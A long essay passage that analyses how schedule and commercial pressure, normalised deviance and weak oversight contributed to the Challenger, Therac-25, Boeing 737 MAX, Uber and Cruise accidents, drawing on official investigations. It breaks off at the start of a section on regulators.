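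NASA had promised Congress and its customers a shuttle that flew routinely, and in 1985 it was planning for 24 flights a year by 1990. It flew nine missions in 1985 and scheduled 15 for 1986, though the Commission thought even nine had strained the system. Some contract workers were working 72-hour weeks. Before Challenger's last flight, technicians took 45 of the about 300 parts it needed from other shuttles because there were no spares.

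The schedule also limited what NASA knew about the O-rings at Challenger's formal readiness review. The review took place on 15 January, while the previous shuttle was still in orbit. That shuttle had launched at 58°F, and inspectors found erosion in a joint between its booster segments, but they did not finish examining the boosters until 19 January. The flights were too close together for the review to consider this latest evidence about cool weather.

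The evidence about pressure during the telephone conference is less clear. The Commission found that Thiokol's managers changed their position at Marshall's urging, "to accommodate a major customer". Boisjoly thought his managers were under a lot of pressure to launch, but Mason testified that NASA's comments had made little difference to him. The Commission questioned everyone involved about rumours of political interference and found no sign that anyone outside NASA had pushed for the launch. NASA had called off a launch attempt on the day of the conference because of crosswinds, but it had no launch limit for the temperature of the joints.

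The House Committee on Science and Technology, which held its own inquiry, found that the push to fly 24 missions a year had caused unsafe operations throughout the agency, but it thought the more basic failure was years of poor technical decisions about the joint. The two judgements are compatible, because the crowded schedule gave managers a reason to prefer the interpretation of the evidence that let them fly, and the evidence was unclear enough to permit that interpretation.

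### Did the managers break the rules?

In *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, Vaughan told Columbia Magazine that she at first took Challenger for "a typical case of misconduct". She later decided that the apparent violations had followed NASA's rules. Mulloy, for example, waived a launch constraint before six flights in a row. In his account, a constraint meant that engineers had to discuss the problem at the next readiness review and show that the damage was still within what they had tested, so a waiver was part of the procedure and did not override a safety rule. Vaughan concluded that the launch was a mistake by people who thought it was safe, partly because they had followed every step, and that the decision was the end point of years of normalization of deviance.

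Her claim about the rules is too generous in at least one respect. NASA required Marshall to report launch constraints to the programme managers above it, and the Commission found that those managers apparently never knew about this one. Even if Marshall's managers sincerely believed that they were following procedure, they apparently did not comply with this requirement.

Other critics object that Vaughan's theory excuses the people who made the decision. Allinson, in *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, a review of her 1996 book, argues that the danger came from choosing to rely on a design that nobody had shown to be safe, and that talk of "risky technology" hides this choice. He also takes NASA's choice of a shuttle with no crew escape system as proof that safety did not come first. He thinks that, because of the telephone conference, the launch cannot be called a banal or inevitable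 mistake.

The argument about the conference is the most convincing of these. Engineers told their managers plainly that night not to launch, whatever had become normal over the previous five years. The missing escape system is weaker evidence about the managers on the call, since NASA had settled that question years earlier. Allinson is also right that Vaughan's book invites a fatalistic reading, because she wrote in it that Challenger could "justifiably be classed as a normal accident", Perrow's term for an unavoidable one. By 2006 she was describing both shuttle disasters as preventable. It is possible to explain why decent people approved the launch without absolving them, and Lund himself told the Commission that he should have noticed the burden of proof shifting.

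Columbia's loss in 2003 followed much the same course, with foam strikes in place of eroded rings. The investigators traced the schedule pressure to 19 February 2004, when NASA was due to launch a part that would complete the American core of the International Space Station. According to Vaughan, photographing the damaged wing would have meant turning the shuttle, which would have lengthened the mission and probably delayed a later launch. She also notes that worried engineers had left a trail of memos about the O-rings but none about the foam, because NASA had treated damage to the heat-resistant tiles as routine maintenance since the shuttle was designed. NASA rewrote its procedures after Challenger, but the White House and Congress continued to set goals they did not fully fund. Vaughan thinks this is why the pattern returned.

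### How the Therac-25 worked

No official body investigated the Therac-25 accidents the way a presidential commission investigated Challenger, so information about how the company developed and managed the software is incomplete, as Leveson notes in *Medical Devices*. Leveson and Turner pieced together the standard account, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), from publicly available documents.

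Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, made the Therac-25 and installed eleven of them in American and Canadian hospitals. The machine treated shallow tumours with a weak beam of electrons, which magnets spread over the area. For deeper tumours, it fired a beam about a hundred times stronger at a metal target to produce X-rays. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. If the strong beam came on with no target in the way, it could kill the patient.

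An earlier model, the Therac-20, guarded against this with interlocks, devices that physically stop a machine from running in a dangerous state, and with protective circuits that worked independently of the computer. AECL left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. One programmer had written that software over several years, building on code for the still older Therac-6 and reusing some routines from the Therac-20.

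Years of use had made the old code seem trustworthy, but it had never hurt anyone partly because the interlocks stopped its errors from doing harm. After the accidents became known, a physicist at the University of Chicago found that one of the fatal errors also occurred on the Therac-20, where it only blew fuses. This is unusually good evidence that the lack of interlocks contributed to the injuries, because both machines had the same software error and only the Therac-25, which lacked them, injured patients.

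### Two software errors

The first error that investigators identified depended on how fast the operator typed. It happened as follows:

1. The operator filled in a form on the screen and typed "x" for X-ray by mistake, when she wanted "e" for electrons. Once she reached the bottom of the form, the computer started setting the machine's magnets for X-rays, which took about eight seconds.
2. She noticed the mistake, moved the cursor up, changed the letter and returned to the bottom before the eight seconds were over.
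3. One part of the program registered the change and moved the turntable to the electron position. The part that controlled the beam checked for changes only near the start of the eight seconds, so it missed the correction.
4. The screen showed the right prescription. The machine then fired the strong X-ray beam with no target in its path.

The error occurred only if the operator corrected the form within eight seconds. Operators became quicker as they entered the same kinds of prescription every day, so the danger grew with their experience. Testers who didn't know the form well would probably have missed it.

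The second error was in a check on the turntable's position. Before treatment, operators could turn the table to a third position, where a light and mirror helped them to line up the patient. The program was supposed to confirm that the table had moved back, but it ran this check only when a stored number was not zero. The program added 1 to this number on every pass through a loop, instead of setting it to 1. The number occupied a single byte of memory, which can hold only the values from 0 to 255, so adding 1 to 255 gave 0, and the program skipped the check on every 256th pass. If the operator pressed the "set" button at that moment with the table out of place, the full beam came on.

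Ordinary testing was also unlikely to find this error. Even a tester who suspected it and pressed the button a hundred times with the table in the wrong place would have had only about a one-in-three chance of seeing it.

Accidents caused by faulty code are less typical than the fame of the Therac-25 case suggests. Leveson and Turner write that most computer-related accidents come from mistakes in deciding what the software should do, such as failing to plan for a particular situation.

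### How the maker dismissed the reports

The Therac-25 gave six known overdoses. Three of the patients died from their injuries, although one of them already had terminal cancer. A fourth died of her cancer a few months after her overdose. A normal single treatment is about 200 rads (a rad is a unit of absorbed radiation), and several of these patients received an estimated 13,000 to 25,000.

AECL had several chances to find the problem:

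- **Marietta, Georgia, June 1985.** A patient said that the machine had burned her. The hospital's physicist asked AECL whether the electron beam could have come on without the magnets spreading it. AECL's engineers told him that this was impossible.
- **Hamilton, Ontario, July 1985.** AECL couldn't reproduce the fault but suspected a switch that reported the turntable's position. It modified the machines and claimed that they were now safer by at least five orders of magnitude, or a factor of 100,000.
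- **Yakima, Washington, December 1985.** A patient developed red stripes on her skin. AECL replied that neither the machine nor the operator could have caused them, and that it knew of no similar injuries. It had investigated the Hamilton overdose only months earlier.
- **Tyler, Texas, March 1986.** The machine displayed "Malfunction 54", which the documentation barely explained. AECL's engineers again failed to reproduce the fault and suggested that the patient had received an electric shock. The hospital found no electrical problem and put the machine back into use. Three weeks after the first accident, it overdosed a second patient.

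The hospital's physicist in Tyler then worked with the operator, repeating her keystrokes until they could produce the malfunction at will. A customer had therefore discovered that typing speed was the trigger. AECL told hospitals to disable the cursor-up key, which hid the first error and left the second in place. In January 1987 the second error caused another fatal overdose in Yakima. Leveson and Turner argue that correcting one bug at a time could not make the machine safe. The missing interlocks would have guarded against both errors. AECL eventually added independent hardware protection under pressure from regulators.

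AECL had done little testing of the software before selling it. Its quality assurance manager told a meeting of users that the Therac-25 had undergone 2,700 hours of testing, then clarified under questioning that he meant 2,700 hours of use. In its 1983 safety analysis, AECL assumed that the program contained no significant errors and considered only hardware faults. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong mode at four in a billion. Such a low estimate may have made things worse, because it gave engineers a reason to doubt the patients.

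Hospital staff had also learned to ignore warnings. The machine often stopped for minor faults, and one therapist reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. Operators could resume most treatments by pressing a single key. In Tyler, the operator pressed it after the first "Malfunction 54" and gave the patient a second overdose. She could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. The hospitals, too, had normalized deviance, and AECL had encouraged this by designing a machine that raised so many false alarms.

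### The missing deadline

Little in this record suggests that AECL was in a hurry. It built a prototype in 1976 and did not sell the fully computerized version until late 1982. Leveson and Turner mention competitive pressure only as the reason AECL and its French partner gave for ending their collaboration in 1981. Leaving out the interlocks presumably saved money, so a cost motive is plausible. AECL may also have faced deadlines that the record omits, since companies facing lawsuits rarely volunteer such information. But the documented facts make sense without deadline pressure. AECL's engineers trusted the software, so they tested it lightly before the accidents and looked elsewhere for the fault for months after the first report. By then, no launch date prevented a proper search.

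Thirty years after the Therac-25 accidents, Leveson observed in *The Therac-25* that many hardware engineers still had great faith in software, and that software often controlled whatever hardware backups remained.

More time would have helped Challenger's crew much more than the Therac-25's patients. Thiokol's engineers already knew about the weak joint, had asked for help with it and wanted to wait for warmer weather. Waiting would probably have saved the crew, though the safety of later crews would still have depended on redesigning the joint. Another year before the Therac-25's release would have done little for its patients unless AECL had spent it looking for errors it didn't believe existed.

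## Boeing 737 MAX: a software fix under competitive pressure

Two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people aboard. Both times, a faulty sensor led the plane's software to push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control. Like the makers of the Therac-25, Boeing had trusted software without an adequate independent check. But there is much more evidence of commercial pressure in this case, most of it from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which draws on about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen interviews. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report and were harsh on Boeing, so the internal documents they quote deserve more weight than their conclusions.

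### Why Boeing kept the old airframe

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its existing A320 with new engines expected to improve fuel efficiency by up to 15%. Boeing was considering an entirely new small airliner, and in January 2011 the head of its commercial aircraft division told staff that it was hard to make a business case for putting new engines on the 737. That spring American Airlines, which had bought only Boeing planes for more than a decade, warned Boeing that it was about to order hundreds from Airbus. By August Boeing had announced a 737 with new engines. One analyst put the cost at about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new aircraft.

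Airbus had also put new engines on an old design, so this decision wasn't reckless in itself. But the 737 dated from the 1960s, when ground crews often loaded luggage by hand, and it sat close to the ground. The engines on the previous version, the 737 NG, had only 17 inches of clearance. The MAX's engines were larger, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher.

The new position changed how the plane flew at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). Engine thrust now tended to raise the nose further, which could lead to a stall, a dangerous loss of lift. In a manoeuvre that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires for certification, pilots also felt the control column slacken when it should have resisted smoothly.

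Engineers considered adding small metal vanes to the wings, but these didn't solve the problem, so they used software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor indicated a high angle of attack, MCAS brought the nose down without any command from the pilots by moving the horizontal stabilizer, an adjustable surface at the tail.

### What simulator training would have cost

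Boeing wanted pilots of the 737 NG to be able to switch to the MAX after a computer course, without time in a flight simulator. The chief project engineer, Michael Teal, told the committee that this was a "design objective". In a contract signed in December 2011, Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per plane if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the discounts could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

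The credit-rating agency Moody's estimated that Boeing made $12 million to $15 million on each MAX, so the discount would have cost it about 7% or 8% of its profit on each Southwest plane, which would not have ruined the programme on its own. Other sales were also at risk. In 2015 Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 warned that a simulator requirement would be "unrecoverable" for some customers, because there were too few simulators. Boeing had already announced in July 2014, two years before the FAA decided, that pilots wouldn't need simulator training.

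By January 2020 the crashes had cost Boeing nearly $19 billion. An "amoral calculator" would risk that sum to save $400 million only if the chance of disaster was below about 2%. Boeing's managers may well have thought the chance was far lower. The messages the committee highlights suggest confidence in the plane, and nobody in them weighs deaths against money.

### How MCAS became dangerous

On 30 March 2016 Teal and the programme's general manager, Keith Leverkuhn, approved a redesign that gave MCAS more authority to move the stabilizer at low speeds. They had a legitimate engineering reason to do so, since the plane had to meet the FAA's requirements for its behaviour near a stall. But planes also fly at low speeds soon after take-off, when pilots have little height in which to recover from a mistake. Boeing later acknowledged to the FAA that it had not repeated its analysis of possible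 failures after the redesign.

The MAX had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the fuselage, but MCAS acted on the reading from only one. In both crashes, false readings from one sensor were enough to trigger it. Boeing had considered a case in which one sensor failed and the other then gave false readings. It judged this extremely improbable and did not analyse it further, although it recognized that a slow pilot reaction could be catastrophic.

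Pilots should have received an alert when the two sensors disagreed. Because of a software error, the alert worked only on planes with an optional display, so it did not work on more than 80% of the fleet. Boeing missed the error in a test in 2015 and discovered it in August 2017. It then planned to wait until 2020 to fix it, and told neither the FAA nor the airlines until after the first crash. The error looks like an ordinary bug, and Boeing blamed its supplier for it, but Boeing itself chose to delay the fix for three years.

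Pilots did not know about MCAS either. Hours after the managers approved the redesign, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know that MCAS had become more powerful. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

By then, Boeing had been playing down MCAS for years. According to the minutes of a June 2013 meeting, emphasizing it as a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact", and staff planned to describe it as an addition to an existing system. CBS News reported that the committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, told reporters the staff had agreed never to talk about MCAS outside Boeing. The quoted minutes support a narrower claim, that Boeing meant to hide how new MCAS was.

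The remaining safeguard was the pilots' reaction. FAA guidance assumes that a pilot will respond to this kind of malfunction within four seconds. In a simulator in November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and called the result "catastrophic". One test can't show how common slow reactions are, but it was a good reason to test more pilots, especially since airline pilots would not know that MCAS existed. Boeing repeated the finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The company found no record of giving any of these documents to the FAA, and said the rules did not require it to.

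### The two crashes

On 28 October 2018 a mechanic in Indonesia fitted a refurbished angle-of-attack sensor to a Lion Air 737 MAX. On the next flight, the sensor gave false readings and MCAS pushed the nose down. A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit's spare seat, told the crew to use two switches to cut power to the stabilizer, and they landed safely. The captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the switches.

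The next day the same plane took off from Jakarta as flight 610, with a different crew. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots fought it, and the plane crashed into the sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people aboard.

Boeing's first bulletin to pilots did not name MCAS. Boeing described the system to airlines on 10 November, after they asked about it. In December an FAA analysis estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. The FAA still let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In January 2019 Boeing proposed that pilots need only read printed material about MCAS.

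On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people aboard. A sensor had again given false readings, and MCAS had activated four times. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had. Boeing has since changed MCAS so that it uses both sensors and no longer activates repeatedly, and in January 2020 it recommended simulator training.

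### How much pressure, and on which decisions

Internal messages leave little doubt that Boeing wanted to avoid simulator training. In March 2017 the chief technical pilot wrote that "Boeing will not allow that to happen", referring to a possible simulator requirement. Nine months later he boasted that he had saved the company "a sick amount of $$$$" by talking airlines out of simulator training. Boeing also gave its technical pilots an award for their work on the simulator-free training. Prosecutors later accused the chief technical pilot of deceiving the FAA about MCAS, but a jury acquitted him of fraud in 2022.

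The clearest link between this goal and a safety decision involves synthetic airspeed, a backup system already on Boeing's 787 that estimates a plane's speed when the usual instruments fail. In 2013 a technical pilot warned by email that making it standard on the MAX would "likely jeopardize the Program directive" to avoid simulator training. In an internal complaint reported by the *Seattle Times*, an engineer said managers had rejected the system three times over cost and training.

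Synthetic airspeed uses the angle of attack, so its failure would have given pilots a clue that a sensor was faulty. That clue might have helped the Lion Air crew. But the Ethiopian pilots correctly diagnosed the problem and still crashed, so this decision probably did not cause the second accident.

The schedule clock is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Senior managers put a countdown clock in their conference room, and Leverkuhn called it an "excitement generator" and a reminder that they had a schedule to meet. The clock shows that they cared about dates, but it counted down to switching on the first plane and flying it. That first flight took place in January 2016, so the clock had run out two months before the managers approved the MCAS redesign.

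In 2012 Boeing reduced testing costs by cutting 2,000 hours from checks that the plane's electronics still worked after changes. The committee did not connect that cut to MCAS in its findings.

Teal's interview suggests that structural secrecy was another cause. When he approved the redesign, he did not know that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond. He said he had relied on the engineers, though none of them formally reported to him. He might not have learned any of this even with a later deadline.

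### Boeing employees who worked for the FAA

The FAA delegates much of its certification work to selected employees of the manufacturer, similar to how governments leave most testing of AI models to the companies that build them. At Boeing, these "authorized representatives" checked designs for the FAA while Boeing paid their salaries, an obvious risk to independent oversight.

Boeing surveyed them in November 2016, and a whistleblower gave the results to the committee. Of more than 520 respondents, 39% said they had experienced undue pressure, and four-fifths of those had experienced it more than once. About 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. In comments, respondents mentioned heavy workloads, schedules and the confusion of having two roles.

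When members of Congress asked about these figures, Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, replied that 97% of respondents understood the process for reporting undue pressure. His reply did not address the 29% who were afraid to use it. The survey is limited because it measured perceptions, and the quoted percentages do not separate respondents working on the MAX from the rest.

The committee documented four instances on the MAX in which representatives kept important information from the FAA, including the slow reaction in the simulator. It conceded that not all four broke FAA rules. The FAA also asked too few questions and did not analyze MCAS in detail itself until after the first crash. In a draft survey from 2020, 43% of responding staff in the FAA's safety division thought the agency delegated too much to industry.

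### The people who raised concerns

Several Boeing employees raised concerns about the MAX before the first crash:

| Date | Concern | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| From 2013 | The MAX lacked synthetic airspeed | Managers rejected it over cost and training |
| December 2015 | The failure of one sensor might disrupt MCAS | Boeing delivered the plane with MCAS relying on one sensor |
| June 2016 | False sensor readings could affect MCAS | Colleagues, particularly test pilots, discounted the concern |
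| June 2016 | MCAS could activate repeatedly | A colleague did not consider this a safety issue |
| June 2018 | Haste and fatigue were harming work at the factory | A senior manager met the employee, but production continued |

The colleague who dismissed the concern about repeated activation added that a pilot could fight MCAS and end up with the stabilizer badly out of position, which is close to what happened on both flights. These warnings came from people whose job was to examine the system, and a few more hours in a simulator could have tested them. Such messages are easy to find in hindsight, though. The FAA alone counted more than 234,000 of its own emails from before the first crash that mentioned MCAS or the sensors.

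Production at the Renton, Washington, plant that assembled the MAX rose from 42 planes a month to 47 in 2017, and Boeing was aiming for 57 in 2019. Parts arrived late, so workers did jobs out of order. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the plant, wrote to the 737's general manager, Scott Campbell, that "all my internal warning bells are going off" and that he was hesitant about putting his family on a Boeing plane.

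They met five weeks later. Pierson says he told Campbell that the military would stop production over such problems, and that Campbell replied that the military wasn't a profit-making organization. Pierson retired early that August. By early September the plant was about 31,000 jobs behind schedule, the *Seattle Times* reported, and some employees had worked nine weekends in a row. When workers suggested a pause, managers refused because of the effect on suppliers, customers and the share price.

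After the Lion Air crash, Pierson wrote to Muilenburg, to Boeing's lawyers and, in February 2019, to every member of its board. A lawyer spoke to him, but the board never replied. The Ethiopian Airlines plane crashed less than three weeks after his letter to the board. Muilenburg told Congress that Boeing had added some quality checks in response to Pierson's concerns, but admitted that it had not slowed production.

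Pierson's warnings deserved a better response, but they don't explain the crashes. He had no part in designing the MAX and did not know about the flaws in MCAS. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that the factory problems he described had contributed to either accident.

### Misjudgment, maintenance and training

Muilenburg acknowledged that Boeing faced competitive pressure every day, but said it "never, never takes priority over safety". Boeing and the FAA maintained that the MAX's certification had complied with the rules. An unfinished FAA review reached the same conclusion a month before the second crash.

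Compliance with the rules fits Vaughan's account of orderly approvals better than it fits deliberate wrongdoing. The broken alert is an exception. The FAA's acting head told Congress that the alert had to work on every MAX because it was part of the approved design. Boeing delivered planes after discovering that the alert did not meet this requirement.

Ordinary engineering misjudgment best explains why MCAS relied on one sensor. The plane already had two, and Boeing later connected both to MCAS with a software update, so it is not clear that using one saved much. Engineers seem to have believed that pilots would easily deal with a malfunction. Commercial pressure better explains why Boeing played down MCAS and resisted simulator training. Those choices made the original mistake more dangerous because regulators and pilots were less likely to notice it.

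Others blame the airlines. Lion Air had a poor safety record, and the European Union banned it from 2007 to 2016. Its mechanic gave investigators photographs that were supposed to show the sensor repair but showed a different plane. If the captain of the previous flight had reported using the two switches, the next crew might have known what to do. At Ethiopian Airlines, the captain had reportedly not trained on the airline's own MAX simulator, and a whistleblower alleged that staff had opened the plane's maintenance records after the crash.

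Some of these failures probably mattered, particularly the missing log entry. But both captains had more than 5,000 hours on 737s, and the Ethiopian plane had no known technical problems before its last flight. Poor maintenance could explain a faulty sensor at one airline, but not why a single faulty sensor could make MCAS repeatedly force the nose down at two airlines.

### The door plug and Boeing's culture since

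On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 at about 16,000 feet. The plane landed safely, and eight of the 177 people aboard had minor injuries, CBS News reported.

The panel blew out after workers at the factory removed four of its bolts for a repair and never put them back. MCAS was not involved. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) statement *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout*, none of the specialists responsible for door plugs was working when someone closed this one. Nobody documented the work properly, so nobody inspected it. Investigators still don't know who refitted the panel, and even one bolt could have prevented the blowout, according to WBHM's *NTSB faults Boeing for lack of safety protocols*.

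In June 2025 the NTSB concluded that the probable cause was Boeing's failure to give its factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. It also called the FAA's inspections and audits ineffective (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The missing paperwork resembles the "process deviations" Pierson listed in 2019, although the NTSB's stated cause doesn't mention deadlines.

In February 2024, an expert panel convened by the FAA to review Boeing's safety culture reported a "disconnect" between senior managers and other employees over safety. Boeing had reorganized the management of its authorized representatives to protect them from interference, but the panel thought managers could still retaliate against them, for example through their pay.

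Kelly Ortberg took over as Boeing's chief executive in the summer of 2024. OPB (2025) reported that a year later the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said he had made many safety improvements but needed to do more. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing about $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. Among other things, it alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed an authorized representative to approve a 737 MAX that did not meet the standards, so that Boeing could deliver it on schedule. If the allegation is true, representatives still faced the kind of pressure they had described in the 2016 survey. But the alleged incident happened before Ortberg arrived, so it is little evidence of whether he has changed the culture.

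## Driverless cars: Uber in 2018 and Cruise in 2023

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. In October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet. These were among the first AI products whose failures led outside investigators to examine the company as well as the machine. The Uber inquiry covered the company's safety culture, but the Cruise inquiry mostly covered what the company told regulators, so it reveals much less about why the defect existed.

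### What Uber's software detected

The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own sensors and driving software. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The car was travelling at about 44 mph when its radar first detected Herzberg, roughly 350 feet away. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the sequence that followed:

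| Seconds before impact | The software's label for Herzberg | Its prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Moving along the next lane, or stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
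| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The system reported no sensor failure. It combined readings from radar, cameras and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), giving more weight to some sensors and to more recent readings. Its label for the woman kept changing, presumably because a person walking beside a bicycle at night was hard to fit into any of its categories.

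The wrong labels did so much harm because Uber had designed the software to discard its record of where an object had been whenever the label changed. The software therefore could not work out that Herzberg was walking across the road. It assumed that unknown objects stayed still and that vehicles and bicycles followed their lane. Uber also had not programmed it to expect pedestrians to cross away from a crosswalk, even though the company trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers and its cars had already driven this route about 50,000 times.

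The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second in an emergency so that it could rule out a false alarm or the operator could take over, but it did not alert the operator when the delay began. When the delay ended, the software could no longer prevent the crash within its braking limits, and Uber had designed it not to brake hard just to soften a collision. It sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

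The discarded tracking history did more harm than the suppressed braking, because it wasted more than four seconds. By the time the software suppressed braking, it was too late to slow the car much. Uber also limited how quickly the software could increase its braking. A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures suggests that braking within those limits, without the one-second delay, would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 mph. In Uber's simulation, later software that kept the tracking history and accounted for jaywalking began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the crash.

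Volvo had equipped the car with its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes were not able to prioritize one system's commands when the two conflicted. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming ideal sensors. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three. By December 2018, nine months after the crash, Uber had changed its radar frequency and agreed with Volvo on which system should have priority. Uber could probably have made these changes before the crash.

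### One operator instead of two

The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the drive. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving, and looked up about a second before impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, and named her distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It also noted that people are very bad at monitoring automation that seldom fails, and found that Uber had not done enough to counter this.

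Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and the other to record anything unusual. It then installed a tablet that made recording simpler and gave both jobs to one person. Fortune (2019) noted that other companies, such as Cruise, used two people. Uber told the NTSB that the change allowed it to run more test cars, which is the clearest sign of production pressure in the official record. A second person could well have prevented the crash, because they might have spotted Herzberg and would have discouraged the driver from watching television.

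The NTSB concluded that Uber's inadequate safety culture contributed to the crash. The self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department or formal safety plan. Its head of operations also served as safety manager, despite having no experience in safety management. The company had a drug-testing policy but never tested the car's operator, even after the crash.

Uber's neglect of its camera footage is much stronger evidence of what caused the crash than the missing drug tests. The NTSB found that drugs played no part in the operator's behaviour, so the missing tests are evidence only of a lax culture. Uber had a camera pointing at each operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings unless someone had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018 the company still caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones, and it fired nine of them. Investigators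 found no sign that anyone had ever checked this operator's footage. She had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. If she often behaved as she did that night, a supervisor could have noticed by watching a few minutes of video.

Uber's earlier record may have been falsely reassuring. Since September 2016, its cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the Uber car. The NTSB also listed causes outside the company. Herzberg had a high level of methamphetamine in her blood, which may have impaired her judgment, and Arizona did not require companies to show how they would manage the risks of testing.

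### The warning and the demonstration

Some further evidence comes only from the press. *The Information* reported in December 2018 that Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's testing operation, had emailed executives and lawyers five days before the crash. According to the report, he wrote that a car was damaged nearly every other day in February and that Uber rarely dismissed operators for repeated bad driving. He reportedly wanted Uber to return to two people in each car and run a much smaller fleet.

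Miller's accident rate is far higher than the NTSB's figure of 37 accidents in about 18 months. He may have included minor scrapes and accidents in cars that people were driving manually, which the NTSB did not count. His complaint about operators closely matches what investigators later found. If Uber had acted on it immediately, there might have been a second person in the car that night.

*The New York Times* reported in March 2018, citing internal documents and unnamed sources, that Uber's self-driving division was preparing a smooth demonstration ride for the company's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, who was due to visit Arizona in April. The division also hoped to launch a driverless service by the end of the year. *Business Insider* later reported that managers had wanted to limit jarring moments for passengers, and that engineers soon afterwards disabled the car's sudden emergency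 manoeuvres.

If that account is right, the suppressed braking was connected to the demonstration. Uber told the NTSB that it wanted to prevent false alarms. Both explanations could be true, because braking hard for a false alarm would also ruin a demonstration. But none of the NTSB's findings mentions a deadline, and the braking delay was the less important of the two software defects. The reports don't link the demonstration to the other defect, the discarded tracking history.

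Prosecutors found in 2019 that they had no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. By then Uber had created an independent safety department, gone back to two operators per car, installed cameras that detected when a driver looked away, and then sold its self-driving division.

### How the Cruise car dragged a pedestrian

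Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate the San Francisco crash. The firm interviewed 88 people and reviewed more than 205,000 documents. Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with California regulators in January 2024, along with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in a Nissan struck a woman who was crossing against the light, and then fled. The impact threw her into the next lane, where she landed less than a second before the Cruise car hit her at about 18.6 mph. Cruise called the second impact unavoidable, and Exponent thought a human driver would probably have hit her too.

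An attentive human would then have stopped to see what had happened. The Cruise car stopped for a moment and drove on, for the following reasons:

1. The software had to work out which part of the car had been hit. The lidar sensors it used for this could see only the woman's raised leg, which was sticking out towards the next lane, so it wrongly registered a collision with the side of the car.
2. Cruise had programmed its cars to make an emergency stop after the most serious collisions but to pull over, out of traffic, after milder ones. The software put this collision in the milder group.
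3. The car was already in the outermost lane, but an error in its map hid this, so it moved off to find a place to stop.
4. It reached 7.7 mph with the woman underneath. It stopped only because one rear wheel was turning differently from the others, which the software treated as a malfunction. It had briefly detected her legs but never identified them as part of a person.

Perrow's theory of accidents in complex systems fits this sequence fairly well. Pulling over is sensible after a minor collision with another car, and the map error would usually have been harmless. But the software could not determine with certainty what the car had hit, and Cruise could have used a more cautious rule that kept its cars still after any collision that might have involved a person. A month later Cruise recalled all 950 of its driving systems and said it had developed an update that would have kept the car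 stationary.

Neither inquiry examined why Cruise had not written such a rule earlier. Quinn Emanuel left the company's safety processes to technical experts, and Exponent's assignment excluded safety culture. *The New York Times* reported in November 2023 that insiders blamed the chief executive, Kyle Vogt, for putting speed ahead of safety in the race with Waymo, Google's sister company. That may be true, but nobody has published a document connecting a deadline to the pull-over rule. GM said in its annual report that Cruise's goal was to deliver its service "as soon as possible", with safety as the "gating metric", but almost any company in the industry could have said the same.

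### What regulators saw

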